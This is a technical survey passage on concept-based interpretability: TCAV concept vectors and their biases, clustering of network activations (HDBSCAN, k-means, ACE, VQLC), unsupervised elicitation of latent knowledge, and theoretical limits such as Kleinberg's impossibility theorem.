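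The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because a whole network learned to recognise the scenes, whereas only a linear classifier, trained on an existing network's activations, learned the concepts. A network could also use toilets when they are large and obvious but miss them in the corner of a picture, so toilets would get a poor average score even though they matter. Still, the result is a reason to distrust an explanation that lists screen doors, since they may be listed only because they occur with bathrooms.

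### Associations, positions and layers

With photographs, nobody knows for certain which concepts a network uses, so a surprising TCAV score could be an error or a discovery. Nicolson and colleagues designed the Elements dataset to avoid this ambiguity. Each picture contains several objects, and a program sets each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture shift and position. It also sets the rule for each class, such as "contains a striped triangle". An accurate network must then be using stripes and triangles, and the researcher knows which other concepts are irrelevant to the rule.

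**Associated concepts.** Nicolson and colleagues trained three networks on different versions of the Elements dataset. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and the directions for red and triangle showed no positive association. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the cosine similarity between the two directions was slightly above zero. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together, and their directions were nearly identical.

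They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the balanced version, only stripes and triangle scored highly across several layers. In the version where only triangles could be red, red scored highly too, although the class does not depend on colour. The network recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used red, and they call the score misleading. Their evidence shows that the network could recognise striped triangles without red, but it could still have learned to use red as extra evidence, because anything red in that version was certain to be a triangle. Testing it on red striped squares would have been more decisive.

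When a layer produces a grid of values for each filter, the concept direction has a component at every grid position, and the component's length indicates how much that part of the picture counts. Nicolson and colleagues made labelled sets in which the stripes were always on the left or always on the right, and the resulting directions were concentrated on the same side as the stripes. For a network that had to find striped triangles on the left, "striped on the left" had a high TCAV score, while the score for "striped on the right" often did not differ significantly from those of random directions. A researcher who varies the position deliberately can use this to show that the network treats the two sides differently. But a researcher who did not notice that most of the examples had stripes on the right could wrongly conclude that stripes do not matter.

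The same labelled set can also produce different results at different layers. In Elements, classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer tested, but the TCAV score for "cross" in the class "solid red squares" suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, classifiers for "striped" were over 96% accurate at every layer tested. The scores at a late layer suggested that stripes have a positive influence on the tiger and leopard classes, while the scores at earlier layers suggested no influence.

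Nicolson and colleagues give a mathematical reason why concept directions in different layers may not match. Moving the activation along a direction in one layer changes the next layer in a way that generally depends on the input, whereas a concept direction is the same for all inputs. They prove that directions in two layers can match for every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with each step along the direction. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. A discrepancy remained even when the researchers searched for the best-matching direction in the later layer.

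One measure of agreement between layers runs from 0, where half the layers score above random directions and half below, to 1, where all score on the same side. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. But 23% of the combinations in Elements and 14% in ImageNet scored 0.5 or less. In these cases, at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest, which a researcher who tests only one layer will not notice.

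Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers compute the directions. *E-TCAV* (2026) reports that, with an estimator called SignalCAV, scores agree across the layers of a network's final block in five datasets. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that TCAV scores depend strongly on the layer and attributed this to directions that match the concept poorly, even where classifiers separate the examples well. They advise choosing a layer by both accuracy and how well its direction matches the concept.

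### What more examples can remove

A direction computed from a labelled sample can differ from the concept's own vector because of variance, where the particular sample happens to be unusual, or bias, where every sample from the same source shares a fault. A larger sample from that source reduces the variance but not the bias.

Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variances of the direction and of each sensitivity fall in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random references. They confirmed this for directions from images, tabular data, text, and models that combine images with text.

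The TCAV score does not always become more stable when the direction does. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the score's variance stayed about the same as *N* grew. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is at or near zero. If an input's true sensitivity is exactly zero, the estimate is positive in about half of all runs, however small the error. If the layer's gradient is also the same for every photograph, the score would jump between 0 and 1 from run to run, with the same variance at any *N*.

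They recommend that researchers who need a stable direction, for example to correct a network, use the difference of averages with as many references as possible. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the references among many runs of modest size and averaging the results, because the variance is then inversely proportional to the number of runs.

Averaging in this way gives a stable number, but that number depends on *N*, the number of references in each run. Suppose the sensitivity is the same for every photograph, its true value is 0.1, and its estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√*N*. With 25 references per run, 69% of the runs give a positive sensitivity, so the average TCAV score approaches 0.69. With 100 references it approaches 0.84, and with 400 it approaches 0.98. The network and the concept are the same in each case, so such averages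 are comparable only if their runs used the same number of references.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, question whether the references should be split at all, since splitting them makes each run's direction noisier. They compute one direction from all the examples and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about a half. If the sensitivities are normally distributed, one setting of the curve gives the same average as the repeated runs, with no larger variance. Another setting gives the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. This suggests that the hard cut-off at zero is the underlying problem, though it doesn't refute Wenkmann and Garreau, whose advice concerns the original score.

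None of these methods removes bias:

| Source of error | More references of the same kind | More positives from the same source | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance features of the references | Shrinks | No change | A larger sample |
| Chance features of the positives | No change | Shrinks | A larger sample |
| Properties that accompany the concept | No change | No change | Balanced sets or matched pairs |
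| Features that all references share | No change | No change | Different references |
| Distractors unrelated to the label | No change | No change | The difference of averages instead of a classifier |

Removing variance can make a biased result more convincing. If the "striped" direction also encodes grass, and grass affects the zebra score, more references and more runs will make the false effect of stripes more statistically significant. The usual test compares the scores with those of random directions, and a direction for grass would pass it easily.

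Drawing new concept examples for every run does not remove bias in the labels if the examples all come from the same pool. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) uses a careful version of TCAV with 20 runs per concept, each with new concept examples and new random ones. It compares these with 20 runs on random images alone and corrects for testing seven concepts at once. In one setting, each run draws 100 concept images from the 452 that rank highest for a "pseudo-label". The selection varies between runs, but if the pseudo-label also favours some other property of the skin, all 20 runs will share that bias.

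Plausible results do not show that concept scores are meaningful either. When Nicolson and colleagues tested a melanoma network, irregular medical features had high TCAV scores for malignant images, as a dermatologist would expect. Many of the scores agreed across layers, and they were similar with random and expert-selected references. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of scores was meaningful, because one came from inaccurate classifiers and the other from directions that were similar for opposite features.

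## How clustering turns activations into groups

Clustering needs no labelled set, so a researcher who clusters activations avoids the labelling errors described so far. Instead, the result depends on a series of choices about how to prepare and compare the activations. The procedure of Bäuerle and colleagues shows this well, because they tried several options at some of the steps and looked at how the groups changed. It has five steps:

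1. Run a collection of inputs through the network and record one layer's activations.
2. If each unit produces a grid of values, replace the grid with one or two summary numbers.
3. Divide each unit's values by the largest absolute value that the unit reaches.
4. Cluster the resulting lists with an algorithm called HDBSCAN, which arranges groups in a tree.
5. Keep only the groups at the ends of the tree's branches, called its leaves.

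### Which inputs to use

The inputs can be anything the network accepts. For networks trained on ImageNet, Bäuerle and colleagues mostly used 1% of the 1.2 million training images, or about 12,000. For two smaller networks, they used the full test sets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles).

Clustering can't form a group for a concept that no input shows, even if the network has learned the concept. It can also miss rare concepts, because the settings that Bäuerle and colleagues used require a group to have at least five members. If one photograph in 5,000 shows a night scene, a sample of 12,000 contains 2.4 night scenes on average, which is too few. A sample of 25,000 contains five on average, but about 44% of such samples would contain fewer than five.

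Clustering can find a group in one sample but not in another from the same source. Bäuerle and colleagues found a group of night images in CIFAR-10's training set but not in its test set. Both sets had the same balance of classes, but their proportions of day and night images may have differed.

In most layers, more inputs also gave more groups and finer ones, presumably because a subdivision such as "red trucks" needs enough examples to form its own group. The number of groups is therefore not a count of the concepts a layer has learned. Bäuerle and colleagues consider this variability acceptable for exploration. They suggest choosing inputs to suit the question, for example by using a single class to bring out finer distinctions.

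### How to summarise a grid

A horse in the top left of a picture and the same horse in the bottom right produce high values at different positions in a unit's grid. If the researcher simply flattens the grids into long lists, the two pictures can end up far apart. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore tried four summaries that ignore position. A unit with only four positions is enough to show how they differ:

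| Values at the four positions | Highest | Lowest and highest | Mean | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 and 8 | 2 | 2 and 3.5 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 and 0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 and 8 | 8 | 8 and 0 |

A strong response in one place can have the same highest value as a strong response everywhere, and the same mean as a weak response everywhere. Also recording the lowest value helps tell these cases apart, but in many layers that value is nearly always zero because the layer turns negative values into zeros.

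The choice affected how clustering grouped pictures of objects against an artificial white background. In an early layer of the image network Inception V3, using the highest value, with or without the lowest, gave one group that mixed these pictures with others that had white or bright areas. This fits the table, since a white shirt in one corner and a completely white background can produce the same highest value. Using the mean gave three slightly different groups of white-background pictures. Using the mean and standard deviation together put most of these pictures into one group.

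The network and the pictures were the same each time, but someone who saw only one of these results might conclude that the layer has one concept for white backgrounds, or three, or only a vaguer concept of brightness. The mean with the standard deviation came closest to an exact group for "artificial white background". Bäuerle and colleagues also found that this summary separated groups best overall, although they used the mean alone for most of their results.

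Flattening the grids gave fewer groups, most of which also appeared with the other methods. The most stable groups tended to appear with every method, which is some reason to trust them more. However, summaries that ignore position largely lose concepts such as "striped on the left", even if the network uses them.

### How to scale the units

Clustering algorithms usually compare activations by the straight-line distance between them, so units with large values have more influence. Suppose unit 17 ranges from 0 to 1 and unit 42 from 0 to 10, and two photographs differ by 0.5 in unit 17 and by 1 in unit 42. Unit 42 then contributes 80% of the squared distance. Dividing each unit's values by its largest absolute value reduces that share to 4%.

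Bäuerle and colleagues rescale each unit's values because later layers can multiply them by any weight, so a unit with small values may matter just as much as one with large values. They divide the values without shifting them, because zero means that a feature is absent and should stay zero.

Scaling can also introduce errors. It gives a unit that produces only faint noise as much influence as any other. Because a single input sets each unit's scale, one odd photograph with a value of 100 can shrink the unit's other values to almost nothing. Their parameter studies varied the summary, the inputs and the clustering settings, but not the scaling, so it is unclear how much these errors matter in practice.

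### Three clustering algorithms

**K-means** starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned activations, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between activations and their centres. *Clustering*, a guide for the software library scikit-learn, explains that the result can depend on the starting centres, so people often run the algorithm several times. K-means also works best on round groups and does poorly on elongated ones.

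Minimising this sum can hide small groups. Suppose a single number describes each photograph. The values for 900 plain photographs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and ten striped ones all have the value 13. With two centres, separating plain from striped gives a sum of 7,500. Cutting the plain photographs in half and adding the striped ones to the upper half gives about 2,170, so k-means favours the second grouping. The striped photographs get their own group only when the researcher asks for six groups or more.

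*Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) identifies this tendency towards groups of similar size as a problem for discovering a language's words without labels, since a few words are very common and most are rare. Methods that build groups from the bottom up recovered the words better in all three languages tested.

**Agglomerative clustering** starts with each activation as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one remains. This produces a tree, which the researcher cuts at the desired number of groups. The groups depend on how the distance between them is measured. Single linkage uses the shortest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other, so one stray activation can join two groups that are otherwise well separated. Ward's criterion merges the pair that least increases the sum of squared distances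 from activations to their group means. This is close to the k-means objective and gives more even group sizes than the other common rules.

**HDBSCAN** looks for dense regions with sparse regions between them. The documentation of hdbscan, a software library for the algorithm, describes how it works:

1. For each activation, find the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. This is its core distance, which is large in sparse regions.
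2. Replace the distance between two activations with the largest of three numbers, namely their two core distances and the original distance. This moves isolated activations further from everything else, so they are less likely to join two groups.
3. Link all the activations, then gradually lower a threshold and cut every link that is longer. The collection falls apart into smaller and smaller pieces.
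4. Whenever a piece splits, check the size of both parts. If both reach the minimum size, they become two new branches of the tree. If one is too small, its members drop out and the rest continues as the same group.
5. Select groups from the tree, and leave every activation outside them ungrouped.

The usual way to select groups favours those that survive over a wide range of thresholds. A group's stability is

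stability = sum over members of (1/*d*ₒᵤₜ − 1/*d*ₛₜₐᵣₜ),

where *d*ₛₜₐᵣₜ is the threshold at which the group appears and *d*ₒᵤₜ is the threshold at which the member leaves it. The algorithm keeps a group whole if its stability is higher than that of the groups it splits into.

Bäuerle and colleagues chose the leaves of the tree instead, because they found the coarser groups hard to understand visually. Suppose a group of 100 vehicles appears at a threshold of 10. At 8, 30 of them drop out, and at 5 the rest split into 40 trucks and 30 ships, each of which stays together until 4. The large group has a stability of 7.75 and the two small ones have a combined stability of 3.5, so the usual method returns all 100 vehicles as one group. Choosing the leaves returns the trucks and the ships separately and leaves the other 30 vehicles ungrouped. If these are all the vehicles in the collection, the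 best recall for "vehicle" falls from 1.00 to 0.40, but someone looking for trucks gets a much purer group.

An ungrouped input may still show a concept clearly, since whether it joins a group also depends on the settings. In a handwritten digits example from the hdbscan library's documentation, a minimum group size of 60 produces only two groups and leaves most of the digits ungrouped. This happens largely because the number of neighbours used for the core distance is also 60 unless the user sets it separately. With the same minimum size but only one neighbour, most digits join a group.

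| | K-means | Agglomerative clustering | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher sets | Number of groups | Number of groups or a distance, and a rule for merging | Minimum group size and number of neighbours |
| Ungrouped inputs | None | None | Those outside the selected dense regions |
| Typical groups | Round and of similar size | Varies with the rule, fairly even with Ward's criterion | Any shape, often of very different sizes |

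Bäuerle and colleagues ruled out k-means because nobody knows in advance how many concepts a layer has, and DBSCAN, an older relative of HDBSCAN, because its density setting has to be tuned for each network and dataset. HDBSCAN's settings need less tuning, and a value of five for both worked well in their tests. But users still decide indirectly how fine the groups should be, through the minimum size and the choice of leaves.

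The groups can reveal distinctions that people might not think to label. In the first layer of a network trained on MNIST, handwritten 1s formed separate groups for left-leaning, upright and right-leaning strokes. But early layers generally gave fewer groups, and these were harder to interpret. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest this is because photographs rarely share the same mixture of colours and line segments. As with the zebra on grass, comparing whole activations can separate pictures that share a property.

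### Clustering parts of images

Clustering parts of images can reduce this problem. Bäuerle and colleagues found a group of photographs of people holding fish. A method that clusters whole photographs cannot easily separate the people from the fish. Ghorbani and colleagues' Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) clusters image segments instead, so it can put the people and the fish into different groups.

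For each ImageNet class, Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 images and divided each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which gives 7,250 segments per class. They enlarged each segment to the size of a full picture, filled the rest with grey, and recorded its activation in a late layer of Inception-V3. Earlier layers were better at matching colours and textures, and later ones at matching objects, so the choice of layer affects which kinds of concept appear.

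They then ran k-means with 25 centres and kept only the 40 segments nearest to each centre, which leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments (14%). As with HDBSCAN, most segments can end up in no group, but here the researcher decides in advance how many to keep. Keeping only the nearest segments should improve purity, but it caps recall, since a group of 40 cannot cover a concept that appears in 200 segments.

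Next, ACE discards groups that come from only a few images. For example, one photo of a police van on grass may yield many grass segments that form a tight group, even though grass is not typical of police vans. Finally, ACE computes a TCAV score for each remaining group, using the group's segments as the positive examples. Any segments that don't belong in the group therefore affect its concept direction, as mislabelled examples would in a labelled dataset.

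Ghorbani and colleagues also tried DBSCAN and affinity propagation, which sets the number of groups automatically and typically produced 30 to 70. They got their best results with k-means, the algorithm that Bäuerle and colleagues ruled out. The two decisions are compatible, because Ghorbani and colleagues discard distant segments and rare groups, which makes up for some of the weaknesses of k-means. But their choice of 25 groups is still arbitrary. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses an earlier layer and, by default, ten groups per class.

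Some concepts appeared more than once. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three groups with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network treats them differently or whether the groups should be merged. Automatic segmentation can also produce meaningless pieces or pieces with several textures, and a property of the whole scene, such as night, may not correspond to any segment.

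### Clustering words in context

Researchers can cluster the activation that a language model produces for each word in a sentence. The same word gets different activations in different sentences, so its occurrences can belong to different groups. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) applied agglomerative clustering with Ward's criterion to BERT, an early language model with 12 layers.

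Dalvi and colleagues started with 250,000 sentences from news articles, containing about 5 million words and other tokens. The algorithm compares every pair of activations, so 200,000 activations form about 20 billion pairs and need about 400 GB of memory. To reduce the number of activations to about 210,000, they removed words that occurred only once or more than ten times, as well as grammatical words such as "the". This filtering, rather than anything about BERT, prevented concepts made up mostly of common words from appearing.

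They cut the tree at 1,000 groups, a number chosen by trial to avoid both very large groups and many tiny ones. Two standard automatic methods for choosing the number gave unreliable results. The tree also shows which groups are closely related. For example, decimal numbers used as percentages and those used for sums of money formed two neighbouring groups, which together make a broader group of decimal numbers. A researcher who wants the broader concept can go one step up the tree. Finding it is harder with k-means, which returns separate groups.

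The words in many groups shared more than one property. One group contained hyphenated adjectives, and another contained superlatives ending in "-est". Such a group alone does not show whether BERT's activations were similar because of the words' spelling, their grammar or both. Dalvi and colleagues gave such groups several labels.

Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, replaced agglomerative clustering with k-means, whose memory use grows only in proportion to the number of words. On the same data, k-means gave more medium-sized groups (a median of 319 words, compared with 275), while agglomerative clustering gave more small groups and a few very large ones. The k-means groups matched grammatical and semantic labels at least as well. This task differs from word discovery, where the findings seem to conflict with these. Hawasly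 and colleagues let several groups share a label, so splitting a common category into many groups does not lower the score.

### Vector-quantised latent concepts

K-means solves the memory problem, but Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, argue that its groups may be less coherent in meaning. Their alternative, VQLC, trains a small network on the activations while the language model itself stays unchanged. The small network has three parts:

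- An encoder turns each activation *h* into a new list of numbers *z*.
- A codebook holds 400 lists of the same length, called codes, and replaces *z* with the nearest code *e*.
- A decoder tries to rebuild the original activation from *e* alone, giving *ĥ*.

Training reduces the loss

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + 0.25 ‖*z* − *e*‖².

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second keeps the encoder's output close to the code. Each code also moves gradually towards the average of the outputs assigned to it. If a code goes unused for too long, the method moves it to an output that the existing codes fit badly. After training, all words with the same code form a group.

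VQLC is close to k-means, which also assigns each activation to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves each centre to the average of its assigned activations. The main difference is that VQLC's encoder can first rearrange the activations so that 400 codes preserve as much information as possible. As in k-means, the researcher has to choose the number of groups, and every word is put in a group, however poorly it fits.

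Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with k-means and with the agglomerative method from *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), which follows the procedure of Dalvi and colleagues. On activations from the language model Qwen2.5-3B, agglomerative clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 words, used 229 GB of memory for 200,000, and failed on larger collections. For 500,000 words, VQLC took about nine minutes and used 2.5 GB, while k-means took about seven minutes and used 17.5 GB. VQLC's memory advantage over k-means may be smaller than it looks, because VQLC processes the data in small batches and the k-means baseline did not. K-means can also be run in batches, with results that scikit-learn's documentation describes as generally only slightly worse than those of the standard version.

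To compare the groups, Yu and colleagues tested four language models on three classification tasks. They averaged the vectors in a group, removed the direction of that average from the activation behind a prediction, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. VQLC's groups caused the largest change in 7 of the 12 model-task combinations, and k-means groups did in the other 5. Many of the differences were tiny. With RoBERTa on news topics, for example, the three methods scored 0.726, 0.722 and 0.718. VQLC's clearest gain was with a Llama 2 model on toxic comments, where it scored 0.123, compared with 0.080 for agglomerative clustering and 0.050 for k-means.

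This test measures whether a group's average direction affects the model, not whether the group matches a concept. A group that mixes sports results with team names could have a large effect on a news classifier even though it contains two concepts.

Yu and colleagues also asked three other language models to rank the methods by how well their groups explained individual predictions. VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of the 12 combinations, agglomerative clustering in 3 and k-means in 1. The prompt included at most ten frequent words or five example sentences for each group, so the rankings could not reflect what the group had left out. It also had a field for each method's name, which could have influenced the rankings if it contained the real names.

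## Whether any clustering method could recover concepts exactly

Bäuerle and colleagues wrote that no perfect clustering for concepts exists, but they gave no proof. This is easy to prove for concepts that overlap. K-means, HDBSCAN and VQLC put each input in at most one group, and so does agglomerative clustering once the researcher cuts the tree. Such methods cannot return exact groups for two different concepts that share an input, even with clean data and a layer that represents both concepts perfectly.

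### Groups that cannot overlap

A zebra on grass belongs in the exact groups for both "striped" and "grass". A partition puts it in only one group, so at least one of the two must be incomplete.

Suppose a collection has 400 photographs. Half show stripes, half show grass, and the two concepts are independent, so 100 photographs show both, 100 show only stripes, 100 show only grass and 100 show neither. If an algorithm finds these four sets, every group is pure, but the 200 striped photographs are split between two groups, each with a recall of 0.5. The same is true of grass. An algorithm that returns only two groups can recover stripes exactly, but then half of each group shows grass, so each group's purity and recall for grass are both 0.5.

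The loss grows quickly with the number of concepts. If *m* independent concepts each appear in half of the photographs, there are 2*ᵐ* combinations, and each combination covers 1/2*ᵐ* of the collection. A group that holds one combination has a recall of

(1/2*ᵐ*) / (1/2) = 1/2*ᵐ*⁻¹

for each concept it shows. For five concepts that is about 0.06, and for ten it is about 0.002. In a collection of 12,000 photographs, the size that Bäuerle and colleagues mostly used, twelve such concepts would leave about three photographs per combination, which is below their minimum group size of five. Real concepts are often rarer than this and depend on one another, so fewer combinations occur in practice, but a photograph also has far more than twelve properties.

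A cluster tree helps only partly. It can place "zebra" inside "animal", but two groups in a tree can't partly overlap. If the tree divides the 400 photographs by stripes and then by grass, one group contains exactly the photographs with stripes, but the photographs with grass are split between two branches. Bäuerle and colleagues keep only the leaves of the tree, which never overlap, so their clusters can't be nested either.

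The limit comes from assigning each input to only one group. Sparse autoencoders avoid it because one input can activate several of their units. Clustering image segments avoids some overlaps, such as the one between people and the fish they hold, but a segment can still be both red and striped.

### The largest difference decides

When an algorithm can return only some of the possible groupings, the sizes of the differences in the activations determine which ones it returns. Suppose the layer represents the 400 photographs with two numbers. Stripes raise one number from 0 to 3, and grass raises the other from 0 to 1. If k-means splits the photographs into two groups by stripes, both groups contain photographs with and without grass. Each photograph is then 0.5 from its group's centre, and the sum of squared distances is 400 × 0.25 = 100. Splitting by grass leaves each photograph 1.5 from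 its group's centre, for a sum of 900, so k-means splits by stripes.

If grass raises its number by 4 instead of 1, splitting by stripes gives a total squared distance of 400 × 4 = 1,600, while splitting by grass still gives 900. k-means therefore splits by grass, although the photographs and their concepts have not changed. Dividing each number by its largest value, as Bäuerle and colleagues do, makes both differences equal to 1. Both splits then give 100, and which one k-means returns depends on the starting centres.

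Rare concepts are at a disadvantage in clustering that minimizes the sum of squared distances within clusters. If an independent concept appears in a share *p* of *N* inputs and shifts the activation by *d*, separating the inputs that contain it from those that don't reduces the sum by *Np*(1 − *p*)*d*². A concept found in 5% of photographs therefore needs a shift about 2.3 times as large as one found in half of them to reduce the sum equally.

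Research on what language models know provides a well-documented example. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using labels. It gives the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and removes the average difference between the two kinds of text. It then trains a small classifier to assign each text a probability of being true. If *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities for the two answers, training minimises

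[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term favours probabilities that add up to 1, and the second favours confident ones.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this requirement does not identify knowledge specifically, because any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana, can also meet it perfectly. If *p*₊ is 1 and *p*₋ is 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for the others, both terms are zero, the lowest possible value. The proof does not show that a simple classifier can learn every such property, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

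Researchers asked the language model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Without the added words, positive reviews were identified well by k-means with two groups, CCS and a method based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. With the words, the accuracy of all three methods fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. K-means and the PCA method separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did many runs of CCS. A classifier trained with labels could still identify the positive reviews, so the activations still contained that information.

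A more realistic distraction had a similar effect. When the prompt included a character called Alice who gave an opinion of the review, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is good evidence that the methods found something other than the sentiment. However, Farquhar and colleagues note that the methods may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence that the model represents what Alice believes.

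Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) partly solved this problem in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* by using clustering to reduce the distraction. They averaged the activations for the two answers to each question, which hides the difference between the answers, and clustered these averages with HDBSCAN. Subtracting the averages within each cluster then removed much of the effect of the added words. With the language model Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.77 for CCS and from 0.51 to 0.81 for the PCA method, compared with 0.94 for a classifier trained with labels. But the method does not distinguish the model's knowledge from its representation of a character's beliefs.

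Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a whole dataset by searching for labels that were logically consistent and that it could predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones for judging truthfulness and checking mathematics. The model did no better than guessing on a task they designed to be impossible, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. It could presumably tell which poems mentioned the sun, but nothing in the task showed that this made a poem better.

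Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, including some trained on labelled examples of an easier task. They used statements by politicians and other public figures, and asked for either political leaning or factual correctness. When they asked for correctness, every method except some combinations of PCA directions gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness. No method was reliable across their tests. These methods use prompts or directions rather than clusters, so the difficulty extends beyond clustering. Without labels, a method tends to find whatever differs most between examples, which may not be what the researcher wanted.

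### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

A famous theorem might seem to supply the proof that Bäuerle and colleagues left out. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered any procedure that takes the distances between inputs and returns a partition, and showed that it cannot have all three of these properties:

- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the partition.
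- **Richness.** For every possible partition of the inputs, some set of distances makes the procedure return it.
- **Consistency.** If nobody increases a distance within a group or decreases a distance between groups, the procedure returns the same partition as before.

Richness, scale invariance and consistency cannot all hold. By richness, some set of distances *A* makes the procedure put all inputs in one group, and another set *B* makes it return a different partition. Multiplying *B* by a small enough number makes each of its distances shorter than the corresponding distance in *A*, and by scale invariance the procedure still returns the different partition. But shrinking distances within *A*'s single group can produce the same distances, so by consistency the procedure must return one group, which is a contradiction. Forbidding the single group does not generally remove the conflict,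 because a longer version of the argument applies whenever one possible partition subdivides the groups of another.

The usual reply is that consistency is too strong a requirement. Suppose a procedure puts zebras and horses in one group. We then shrink the distances among the zebras and among the horses, but leave the distances between zebras and horses unchanged. The animals now form two clear groups, but a consistent procedure must still keep them together.

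In *Clustering Redemption*, Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018) therefore require the same partition only if the best number of groups stays the same. They choose that number with a version of the "elbow method". If OPT*ₖ* is the lowest cost of any partition into *k* groups, the best number is the *k* that makes OPT*ₖ*₋₁ / OPT*ₖ* largest, which is where going from *k* − 1 to *k* groups reduces the cost by the largest factor.

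With this change, the three properties are compatible, and single linkage satisfies all three. K-means does not satisfy them for all data, but Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that it does when the groups are well separated and similar in size. Every input must be at least α times as far from any other group's centre as from its own, for some α above 5.3, and the largest group may be at most 1.5 times the size of the smallest.

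Kleinberg's theorem rules out a clustering method that meets all of its conditions for every possible set of distances. A researcher only needs good groups for one layer and one collection of inputs, so the theorem does not by itself show that concepts are unrecoverable. For example, k-means violates consistency, one of Kleinberg's conditions, on some data but can still return exact groups on other data.

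The three properties also concern only distances, so a method that has them may still find no concepts. If the photographs within each of the four sets of 100 have nearly identical activations, the sets easily meet Cohen-Addad and colleagues' conditions for k-means, but each set contains only half of the striped photographs or none of them. Single linkage has all three revised properties even though it is sensitive to stray activations.

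### Which grouping counts as correct

The 400 photographs can be sensibly divided in at least two ways, by stripes or by grass, and nothing in the activations makes either division the true one. Hennig (2015) argues in *What are the true clusters?* that the same objects usually fall into real categories in many ways, so researchers should state what kind of group they want before they choose a method. For example, biologists who want to identify species should avoid k-means if members of one species vary widely in size, because k-means penalises large distances within a group.

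Hennig holds that some groupings are better than others for a given purpose. Reality limits which ones work, and researchers can explain and criticise their choices. A category can also be real without forming a cluster. For example, men and women may answer a survey so similarly that no algorithm could separate them from the answers alone.

*Clustering: Science or Art?* (Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson, 2009) argues that it is dangerous to test a clustering algorithm by comparing its groups with existing class labels. Different subsets of the measurements can support completely different groupings, so an algorithm may find a reasonable grouping that doesn't match the labels and get a bad score. The paper proposes judging a clustering by how well it serves its purpose.

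Purity and recall therefore measure how well a group matches a concept, not whether the algorithm made a mistake. A recall of 0.5 for "grass" shows that the group is a poor match for grass, which matters if someone intends to call it "grass". A researcher could adjust the scaling until grass formed an exact group, but would need to know in advance to look for grass, and the main attraction of clustering is that it doesn't require this knowledge.

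### When recovery has a guarantee

Some methods that do not use clusters can recover concepts exactly under certain conditions. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) assume that *K* concepts generate each image in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* Each concept has a score, such as the length of a bird's beak, and *z* is the list of scores. They also assume that the network's activation is *e* = *Dz*, where *D* is a *K* × *K* matrix that mixes the scores without losing information. The task is to find a matrix *M* such that *Me* contains the original scores, possibly reordered and rescaled. Concepts that a method can recover this way are called identifiable.

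If a method recovers the scores, a cut-off on each score gives an exact group for a yes-or-no concept. These groups can overlap, so the partition argument does not apply. But the set-up assumes that the layer represents every concept linearly and that there are no more concepts than numbers in the activation. The second assumption usually fails for complex scenes, as Fong and Vedaldi noted.

Even these assumptions are not enough. Leemann and colleagues cite Locatello and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that no method can separate the factors behind a dataset without labels or further assumptions. For example, if two scores, *z*₁ and *z*₂, are independent and follow the same normal distribution centred on zero, then (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 are also independent and follow that distribution. The data fit both pairs equally well, so no method could tell which pair generated them.

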